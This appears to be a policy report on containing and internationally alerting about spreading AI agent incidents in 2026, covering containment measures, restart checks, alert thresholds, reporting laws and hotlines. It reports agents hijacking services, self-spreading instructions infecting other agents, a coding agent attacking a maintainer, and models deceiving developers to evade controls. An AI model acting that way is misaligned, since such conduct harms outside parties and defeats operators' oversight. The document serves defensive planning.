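CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) tre containment as a separate phase before eradication and recovery. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61*, a summary of NIST's older guidance, lists factors to consider when choosing a containment measure, including the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the services people depend on, the time required and how long the fix must last. The table applies similar criteria to six measures. Its times are rough estimates for a company that already accepts that it must act. Persuading a company to act may take far longer.

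| Measure | Who can order it | Speed | What it breaks | Reversible? | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | The organisation that issued them | Minutes each, but hours to find them all | Other services that use the same credentials | Yes, with new credentials | Little, if logs survive; responders lose sight of what the agent would have done next |
| Suspending an account | The provider, cloud host or platform | Minutes | All the customer's work through that account | Yes | Running sessions, and data that the company deletes with closed accounts |
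| Pausing a model | The provider, or a government with authority over it | Minutes to hours | Every customer's use of the model | Yes, but approval may take weeks | The unsaved state of running agents |
| Taking down hosting | The cloud host, or authorities in its country | Minutes; days if a court must approve | Everything else on those machines | Partly; unsaved data is gone | Working memory and temporary files |
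| Blocking traffic | The affected party or its network operator, and a state for its own networks | Minutes | Legitimate traffic from the same addresses | Yes | Little, beyond a record of further attempts |
| Patching | The software's maker writes the patch; each owner installs it | Hours to weeks | Some downtime, and occasionally other software | Usually, though this reopens the hole | Traces of the intrusion that the update overwrites |

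The quickest measures in the table are quick only for whoever controls the system. A Japanese firm can block traffic in minutes, but this protects only the firm. Taking down the Irish machines would protect everybody, but it could destroy the best record of what the agent had done unless the host first copied the disks and working memory.

Revoking an agent's credentials can stop it without disrupting the rest of the system, but an agent rarely has only one credential. NHI Management Group, an industry group concerned with the accounts that machines use, warns that revoking one session of a shared account may leave others open. Security teams may have to revoke the parent identity and every credential issued from it at the same time. When companies in three countries issued those credentials, coordinating the revocations is a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one. If two companies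 act at noon and the third acts at midnight, the agent can keep working through the third and perhaps obtain new access to the other two.

Several contributors to the workshop reached a similar view. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued in a workshop abstract (NIST, 2026) that the classical stages of incident response still hold for agents, but that containment must restrict what an agent is allowed to do rather than isolate its part of the network. ExecutiveGov reports that Internal Report 8621 lists this kind of containment and revoking credentials among the areas that need more attention. NIST is considering separate guidance for attacks on AI systems and for harm from misuse or malfunction, but MeriTalk notes that the agency's road map sets no deadlines, so a protocol drafted now would have to work without that guidance.

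The usual lists of measures omit adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions, which operators could do within minutes without switching anything off. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added such a warning, the agents became almost completely immune, and the researchers could not breed an idea that overcame it. In many cases, a warned agent persuaded an affected one to clean up its own instructions. The warning would do nothing against stolen credentials or altered software, and the tests covered only a few models, so it should only supplement the other measures.

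Blocking traffic would also have hampered the attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which in its main form relied on an outside server. Agents restricted to an approved list of addresses could not have reached that server. A ready-made filter on what assistants store in memory caught every contaminated entry, but it also wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless entries that looked like instructions. The assistant software in the experiment used neither the address list nor the filter by default.

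No provider can pause a model that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and redistribute them indefinitely. The developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with which the harmful content reached 85% of assistants in the simulated communities, has published weights. Responders can still act against the machines a downloaded model runs on, its credentials and its traffic, but they must find each copy that is causing harm.

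### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A worldwide model pause has happened once, for a reason unrelated to a spreading incident. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is a general-purpose model, while Mythos 5 has tighter access controls and is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Three days later, at 5.21pm Washington time, the company received an export-control directive. According to the company statement quoted by Willison (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic employees.

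The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Fortune (2026) reported that the government worried users could get past the models' safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) notes that the order took effect immediately, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day and left its other models running.

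The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had already re-enabled Mythos 5 on 26 June for a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to GovCon Wire and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The shutdown was fast but indiscriminate. Anyone abroad using Mythos 5 to protect a hospital or a power grid lost it at the same moment as anyone misusing it, and American defenders had priority in getting it back. In a real agent incident, a pause like this could leave responders without a tool they were using in the middle of their work.

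The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. For containing incidents, it would be more useful to be able to pause one version of a model, one region or one type of tool, and to exempt named emergency users. These controls would give a provider many options between doing nothing and switching everything off, but it has to build them in advance.

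### What to check before a restart

The June shutdown also shows the problem with stopping a model before anyone has settled the conditions for restarting it. Fortune reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government, and Constellation Research complained that the US had no set process for approving such models. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, which made the restored model slightly less useful to customers.

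OpenAI handled a smaller restart more methodically. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after failures that its existing tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, began monitoring the agent's whole course of work, and gave users more visibility and control. It found that improving the model's results on the new tests also made the model behave more safely in actual use. OpenAI's quick repair in early July was no substitute for these steps, and its agents soon reached the open internet afterward.

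The October practices suggest replaying the incident, but a single replay proves little because the same model may behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov lists this variability among the difficulties that the workshop identified. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. A provider can do that overnight, but a small agency with one copy of the affected system may not be able to.

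Responders also have to look for what the incident left behind. In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one contaminated file kept affecting new assistants for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Resetting an assistant's memory did not end an outbreak, because the next contaminated file could affect the assistant again. Some chains of infection paused for more than 20 steps and then resumed, so a few quiet days are not enough reason to restart. Before restarting, somebody needs to replace every exposed credential, clean or quarantine shared files as well as agents' memories, and discard any half-finished jobs, because inherited jobs led agents into harm in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

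Countries that restart at different times can undo each other's work. In the two-country example, a joint cut of 50% gives an eigenvalue of 0.9, which ends the spread slowly. If each country starts with 100 new cases per generation, it still has 35 after ten generations, about two days, and takes 44 generations, about nine days, to fall below one. Suppose country A sees the numbers falling and lifts its measures after ten generations, while B keeps its own in place. The eigenvalue rises to about 1.6. Three generations later, new cases have risen from 35 to about 145 in A and about 61 in B.

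For a shared fault, by contrast, restarting one country at a time is safer. If the provider's fix fails, only the first country suffers, and the others can wait for its results. Within a country, a small, closely watched group of users can likewise go first. Before lifting a measure, a responder therefore needs to tell other responders which pattern it believes it is dealing with, what it has checked and how many new cases it still sees, and give them enough time to object or set up their own defences.

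## When an incident should trigger an international alert

Countries can only stop a spreading incident together if the first one to notice it tells the others, and that country has to decide whether to send an alert before it knows much about the incident. A false alarm wastes a night's work for responders abroad and makes them trust the country a little less, but if the country stays silent about a real incident, they lose time they could have used to limit the damage.

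A simple rule weighs one mistake against the other. Let p be the probability that the incident is real, F the cost of a false alert and L the loss that a true alert would avoid. Sending the alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × L. Alerting is the cheaper choice when the second number is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + L)

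If F is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. At that probability, 50 alerts will be false for every one that is true, and sending them all still does no more harm than staying silent. Because the threshold is so low, a responder doesn't need a good estimate of p, which it will rarely have in the first hours. If it can't honestly say that p is very low, it should send the alert.

L covers only the loss that an alert can still prevent. When OpenAI found the Medicare access in August, the agent had left the portal long before, so L was fairly small. In a spreading incident, L starts high and shrinks with every hour the alert is delayed. Most of L also falls on other countries, while the sender bears much of the embarrassment of a false alarm. A responder that counts only a tenth of L will wait until p reaches 17%. States therefore have good reason to agree on triggers beforehand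 instead of leaving each alert to the sender's judgement.

### The health regulations as a model

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005), which bind nearly every state, replace this calculation with four questions that an official can answer quickly. Is the event's impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, the state must notify the WHO.

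A state skips the questions for smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype, because a single case of any of these is enough. It must work through the questions every time for a longer list of diseases that includes cholera, plague and Ebola.

The regulations give a state 48 hours to assess an urgent event and 24 hours after that assessment to notify the WHO. Each state runs a national focal point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. Even if a state doesn't report an outbreak, the WHO may act on news reports or other unofficial sources and ask the state to confirm them. The state then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

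The questions apply to agents quite easily if the last one is about restrictions on a model or provider instead of travel. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, the answer to at least two of them was already yes. An attack by AI agents on that scale was unusual, and since nobody knew who was running them, they might have been active in other countries too. An alert the next day might have prompted agencies such as Services Australia to search their logs almost eight weeks before OpenAI's email.

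The model has two limits here. No equivalent of the WHO exists to receive the alerts, so responders would have to send them to one another. Governments can also report only what they know, and companies are often the first to know about an agent incident.

### The eight gates

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) adapted the health regulations and similar rules from finance, aviation and nuclear safety to AI incidents. They began with 27 possible criteria and kept eight, which an assessor works through in order. This leads to one of three outcomes: "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if sharing information or offering help is enough, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

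| Gate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident, and how sure is the assessor? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude the field, as it often does for military uses? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate without waiting for harm |
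| 4. Pattern | Do earlier incidents within a set period share the same root cause? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | Is there a recognised type of harm, and is it severe (Level 4) or catastrophic (Level 5)? | Continue to gate 6 |
| 6. Spread | Does containing the incident require other countries? | Escalate if the harm is at Level 4 or above; otherwise alert |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Counts towards escalation in its own right |
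| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that others share? | If so, alert |

Gomez and colleagues left out intent on purpose, because responders can rarely establish it early on and the health regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Gate 1 is harder to apply in the first hours, because an affected party may see only strange traffic, with no proof that AI is involved. Recording a degree of confidence helps only if "possibly" is enough to pass the gate.

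### The test on ten incidents

To test the framework, Gomez and colleagues took ten cases and asked at which gate each would have triggered a response, given the evidence available at different times. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome changed.

| Incident | Outcome | Reason or complication |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
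| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised deepfakes, up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Pattern, then harm |
| A database of Moltbook, the social network for agents, lay open, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Pattern, then harm |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
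| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
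| A pro-Russian network of over 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe incidents with a clear AI cause. It worked less well on the deepfakes and the psychological harm. Both scored Level 3 in several categories of harm but did not reach Level 4 in any, and the framework has no way to combine scores across categories. Gomez and colleagues still record both as escalations because they judged the overall pattern severe. That judgement seems sensible, but it does not follow from their severity scale.

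Gate 3 has problems too. The espionage campaign passed through it, although the published summary of the gate doesn't mention cyberattacks. The coding agent case received only an alert, even though Gomez and colleagues chose it as an example of loss of control. Nobody had identified the developer, so nobody could say whether the developer had lost control.

The evidence for the framework is thin. The team that designed it also scored it, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The two Russian cases overlap, and only the espionage campaign and the coding agent involve agents acting against outsiders. The framework is a good checklist, but nobody has yet shown that two governments would reach the same answer using it.

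OpenAI's near miss of 5 July would be a more relevant test. Agents had taken control of an internal service, so the framework would have called for at least an alert, and arguably an escalation. This was four days before the Hugging Face intrusion began, but only OpenAI knew about the near miss.

### What companies must report, and when

AI developers usually see the danger first and have the least incentive to report it, a problem Gomez and colleagues call detection asymmetry. Alerts between states will therefore often depend on what the law requires companies to disclose. The table shows these disclosure requirements as of December 2026.

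| Rule | Status | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | In force | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Largely on hold | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
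| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for finance | In force | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it |

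The three American states use the same definition. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
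- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anybody is hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face intrusion was arguably not reportable under any of these laws. It injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, and it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just used every means available to finish their task. Arnold and Llerena object that a company must answer such questions before it has to report, although reports are meant to help answer them.

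Requiring confirmed harm raises the formula's threshold to nearly 100%, and much of L is gone by the time that threshold is met. Gomez and colleagues would drop this requirement when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. A spreading agent incident could easily meet all three conditions.

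European law has a similar weakness. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). Gomez and colleagues point out that nobody can apply the fundamental-rights test under time pressure, because a company would first have to list every relevant obligation and work out what a breach of each would look like in its own data.

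Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules defining them to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the duty probably has little to apply to. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in 2025. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026), Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz criticised the draft for assuming a single agent and a single occurrence, and expected it to become binding in August 2026. There is no clear sign that the Commission has adopted a final version.

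That leaves Article 55, which companies have applied unevenly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI also filed a report about DseWiki, though the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It filed no formal report on the RubyGems security incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026).

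One uncertainty is whether the AI Act covers tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think the Act doesn't apply to incidents before a model's release, while a Commission official argued that it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. This is a large gap because nearly all the known incidents of 2026 came from tests.

DORA is better designed for early warning. Gomez and colleagues praise its measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, two affected member states or a cost above €100,000. It also requires financial firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause, whereas SB 53 treats each incident separately and could miss a thousand small failures of one model. If an agent seriously disrupts a European bank, DORA requires the bank to report within a day, while the agent's provider may have up to 15 days, so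 the first legally required report of a fast-moving incident could well come from a victim.

All these rules also depend on an incident having a beginning. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for constant low-level harm in many countries, such as the psychological harm in their test. Under these conditions, a trigger based on cross-border harm would fire either permanently or never. They suggest copying banks, which track their usual losses from fraud and react when losses exceed a set tolerance. The same approach would suit agents that regularly overstep their limits in small ways, and a sudden jump in the rate would justify an alert. But it needs a reliable baseline, and for now mainly the providers have the data to set one.

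Company deadlines and government deadlines also add up. Under New York's law, a provider may take 72 hours to report an incident. If the United States then followed the timetable of the health regulations, it would have 48 hours to assess the report and 24 to notify others, for a total of six days. An incident that doubles once a day would have grown 64-fold by then.

Even then, the report might not leave the country. SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, allows California to pass reports to its legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government, but lists no foreign body. The US–China channel on AI has no published triggers, so it doesn't settle whether a report would be shared abroad either.

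A protocol should also accept evidence from sources other than developers. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) describes Russian influence campaigns that left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them. Outside researchers uncovered what had happened at DseWiki.

### Control incidents, near misses and the people affected

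The voluntary US practices of October 2026 cover some of what the laws omit. Under them, an event is a "control incident" only if an AI system takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or safeguards an operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A near miss falls short of this but presents "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. The official term is "SI control incident" because US agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

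Neither definition requires harm. National Law Review adds that the AI is the source of these incidents, whereas the computer system is the target in an ordinary cyber incident, and that the harm need not involve hacking. An agent that makes a payment or moves machinery without permission could also qualify. By this definition, the events of 5 July were already a control incident inside OpenAI. Under the practices, companies would voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency, so a responder abroad learns of them only if the US government passes them on.

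TechRadar objects that the practices are written for organisations that train and test agents, while none of the outside organisations that agents reached in these incidents was doing either at the time. The criticism is only partly fair, because the practices also call for developers to notify compromised parties, including those an agent merely passed through, and to share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders.

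Even so, the practices leave an affected party waiting for someone else to notice the incident. The recommended monitoring omits the accounts and permissions an agent uses in other people's systems, which affected parties can often log themselves. The article's author works for a security company and has a commercial interest, but the Hugging Face case, where the victim noticed first, supports the argument. A protocol must therefore let an affected party raise an alert without knowing whose agent it has found, for example when it sees unexplained automated activity through valid accounts.

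### Two levels of alert, and the cost of false ones

Triggers that include near misses and unexplained activity will produce many false alerts. A two-level system reduces the work these create for recipients. The sender uses an information alert to ask the recipient only to check its logs and stay reachable, and an action alert to ask it to join a call and prepare containment measures. The two levels correspond roughly to "alert" and "escalate" in the framework of Gomez and colleagues.

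Suppose, as before, that a false action alert causes a loss of 1 and a true one avoids a loss of 50, while a false information alert causes a loss of only 0.1 and a true one avoids a loss of 30. An information alert is better than silence once p exceeds 0.1/30.1, or about 0.3%. Moving up to an action alert adds 0.9 to the loss if the alert is false and 20 to the loss avoided if it is true, so it is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.9/20.9, or about 4%. With a single alert level, the threshold was 2%, so the responder can now send a warning much earlier and wait for somewhat better evidence before sending an action alert.

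Too many false alerts still do damage. Suppose 40 countries take part and each sends one false alert a month to all the others. One mistake a month seems harmless to the country that makes it, but every country would receive 39, more than one a day. Soon its staff will treat alerts as routine, much as Services Australia treated OpenAI's email. There is evidence of this effect from tornado warnings in the United States. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false.

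Inattention reduces L in the formula. If recipients act on only one alert in five, L falls from 50 to 10 and the threshold for a single-level alert rises from 2% to 9%. If annoyed recipients also make each false alert twice as harmful to the sender, the threshold reaches 17%. Senders would then stay silent about many real incidents, and recipients would ignore most of the alerts they received.

Sending an alert only to the countries at risk lowers the probability needed to justify it. If a false alert causes each recipient a loss of 1 and the incident threatens only one country, alerting all 39 others is justified only when p exceeds 44%, while alerting that country alone is justified at 2%. When the sender doesn't know which countries are at risk, it can send an information alert to all of them and reserve action alerts for those that use the same model version or have accounts on the affected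 service.

States should also record each alert's trigger and outcome. With the costs assumed here, a trigger is too loose if fewer than about 4% of its action alerts prove real. If nearly all do, the trigger is probably too strict, and responders are missing incidents they should have shared.

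## How alerts travel between national responders

A responder sending an alert needs an office abroad that will answer at that hour. Security teams, police, diplomats and nuclear regulators have each built networks for urgent messages between states. Nobody built these networks with AI agents in mind, but several of them could carry an alert.

### The networks that already exist

| Network | Who belongs | What it carries | Fit for agent alerts |
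|---|---|---|---|
| Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) | Over 700 teams in more than 100 countries, companies included | Technical warnings and requests for help | Good for details, but voluntary |
| EU CSIRTs Network | The EU's national computer emergency teams | Technical details of incidents | Good within the EU |
| EU-CyCLONe | The EU's national cyber crisis authorities | Joint assessments for ministers | Good for a large incident, too senior for a first clue |
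| UN directory of cyber contacts | Diplomats and technicians from over 110 states | Nothing itself; it lists whom to call | Widest reach, no duty to act |
| 24/7 cybercrime contacts | About 80 states under the Budapest Convention | Requests to preserve data and assist investigations | Good for saving logs, but needs a suspected crime |
| Nuclear early-notification convention | Over 120 states | Notice of accidents whose radiation may cross a border | A good model, but only for nuclear accidents |
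| Network of AI safety institutes | About ten governments' institutes | Methods for testing models | Has the expertise, but no night desk |

FIRST dates from 1990, the year after a computer worm showed how badly response teams communicated with one another. Companies also belong to it, so a national responder can use it to find a cloud host's security staff directly. But membership depends on trust between teams, which political conflict can destroy. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022.

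In the EU, technicians compare evidence in the CSIRTs Network, while officials in EU-CyCLONe prepare decisions for their governments. EU law also requires a national authority to inform other affected member states of a significant incident without undue delay, whereas FIRST cannot impose such a duty.

The UN directory, which opened in 2024, lists contacts for participating states. UN staff maintain the list and test whether the contacts respond, but they don't relay alerts. Any state may join, so even governments with no alliance can find each other's contact details.

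The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires each party to keep a contact on duty day and night, and these contacts form a network. When another party asks, the contact can have a company preserve data for at least 60 days while that party submits a formal request. This could be very useful in an agent incident, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. However, the network serves criminal investigations, and in the first hours nobody may know whether a crime has occurred. A newer UN convention provides for a similar network. China and Russia, which do not belong to the Budapest Convention, have signed the newer one, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

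Apart from the International Health Regulations, the clearest duty to warn other states comes from nuclear safety. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union announced it only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires a government to notify the countries at risk immediately, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The government must also supply a set list of facts, including the established or assumed cause. Allowing an assumed cause would suit agent incidents very well. The rest of the convention is harder to apply to agents, because a weather forecast can show which countries lie in the path of a radioactive cloud, but there is no comparable way to predict which countries an agent will affect.

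The AI institutes, such as Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, now call their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call, which several governments and AI companies signed in November 2026, describes this network as valuable for making test methods and results easier to compare, but gives it no role in alerts (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Staff at these institutes may be the best people to interpret an agent's transcript, so each national responder should be able to reach one of them at night. Cybersecurity teams should handle the alert itself because they are already on call overnight.

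### The US–China channel

Until September 2026, the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced models, had no dedicated channel between them for AI incidents. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government published nearly the same sentence the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

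Neither sentence defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line. A week after the summit, the American side still seemed to be working on the details. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, then said Washington would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

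Bessent gave a fuller description on 10 November, saying the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that each government would give notice of incidents involving its own models. If the channel covers only those incidents, it has a large gap. In mid-July Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it but did not know whose model they used. A government in that position would not have been expected to send an alert.

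Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, disagreed about the likely triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, suggested that one trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare access would have met Triolo's criterion but not Chan's. Triolo also pointed out that both governments first need laws requiring their own companies to report serious incidents.

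The November talks settled very little in public. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for better communication and coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

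The dialogue between US and Chinese officials was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. There is no clear public sign that it took place, let alone that it produced triggers or named contacts.

聯合新聞網 also reports that the two governments prepared the dialogue through their trade consultations, with Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the lead officials. This gives the channel powerful sponsors, but it could also tie it to the trade dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. An alert line should keep working when trade talks break down. Triolo's suggestion of dedicated technical staff would help, because two duty officers can confirm a message even when their ministers are not talking.

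Even a hotline with no agreed triggers has some value. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, warns that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A call within the hour would be more reassuring than silence, though it would not prove innocence.

### The Paris Call

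The second agreement of 2026 came from a meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November, and the Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's copy lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, instead counts six countries and ten companies. Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

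The declaration's third commitment covers information sharing, reporting and early warning. It describes rapid alert systems as essential and says they should build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. It extends to "AI control incidents" and other warning signs of serious harm, so it could include near misses. Messages may pass between companies and governments, between governments, or between companies.

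The declaration's wording is weaker on the details. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They name no contacts and set no deadlines, so a duty officer in Oslo can't yet learn from the declaration whom to call. The companies make a more concrete promise to build ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This could matter a good deal, because most of the incidents of 2026 came from tests.

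OpenAI signed the declaration but Australia did not, so it would have only partly covered the Medicare case. Brazil and India belong to neither the declaration nor the US–China channel, so a protocol that relied on these two agreements would leave them out.

### Hub, mesh or regional relays

A link between two national responders is a contact that both sides keep current and test, with phone numbers and security keys exchanged in advance. In a full mesh, every pair has a direct link, so 30 responders need 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 links. If one of the 30 serves as a hub and passes on everyone's messages, 29 links are enough. In a third layout, regional groups relay messages to each other.

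The table assumes five groups of six. It also assumes that each hub or relay has a 10% chance of failing to pass on an alert in the first hour, independently of the others. The last column covers two ordinary responders in different regions, both at their desks.

| Layout | Links | Most steps an alert needs | Chance that it gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 435 | 1 | No relay that could fail |
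| Hub | 29 | 2 | 90% |
| Regional groups, one relay each | 35 | 3 | 81% |
| Regional groups, two relays each | 85 | 3 | 98% |

The hub needs few links, but if it fails, every country loses contact at once. It also needs a host that all 30 governments trust, a role the nuclear agency got through a treaty. A single relay per region is even less reliable than the hub because each alert has to pass through two offices that might not respond. Adding a second relay to each region requires 50 more links and removes most of the risk, because a region loses contact only when both of its relays fail.

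A full mesh of 435 links takes less work to maintain than it might seem. If each link needs a 15-minute test every month, a responder with 29 links spends just over seven hours a month on tests. A large agency could absorb that easily, but a team of three would notice it. With 150 countries, the mesh needs 11,175 links, and each responder would spend about 37 hours a month on tests.

The best arrangement is probably for every responder to link to two relays in its region, and directly to responders in the few countries that host the large providers and cloud companies, since those countries can stop the most agents. Regional groups already exist, such as APCERT in the Asia-Pacific, which includes teams from China, Japan and Australia.

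Overlapping routes are worth having. Under the losses assumed for triggers, a false action alert does 1 unit of harm and a true one prevents 50. At the 4% threshold for sending it, an alert that arrives prevents 0.04 × 50 = 2 units of harm on average. A second, independent route cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 1%, which prevents another 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 units. The extra route is therefore worthwhile if the burden of using it is less than about a fifth of the harm from one false alert, which is surely true of a phone call.

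The saving from a second route depends on the two routes failing independently. If half of all failures block both routes, such as through a shared email provider, the chance that both fail is about 5%, and the second route saves only half as much. During an agent incident, the agent may also have gained access to the email system. One route should therefore avoid the internet services that the others use, and one should survive political disputes. For example, the nuclear agency kept exchanging information with Moscow after FIRST suspended its Russian members.

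### The first message

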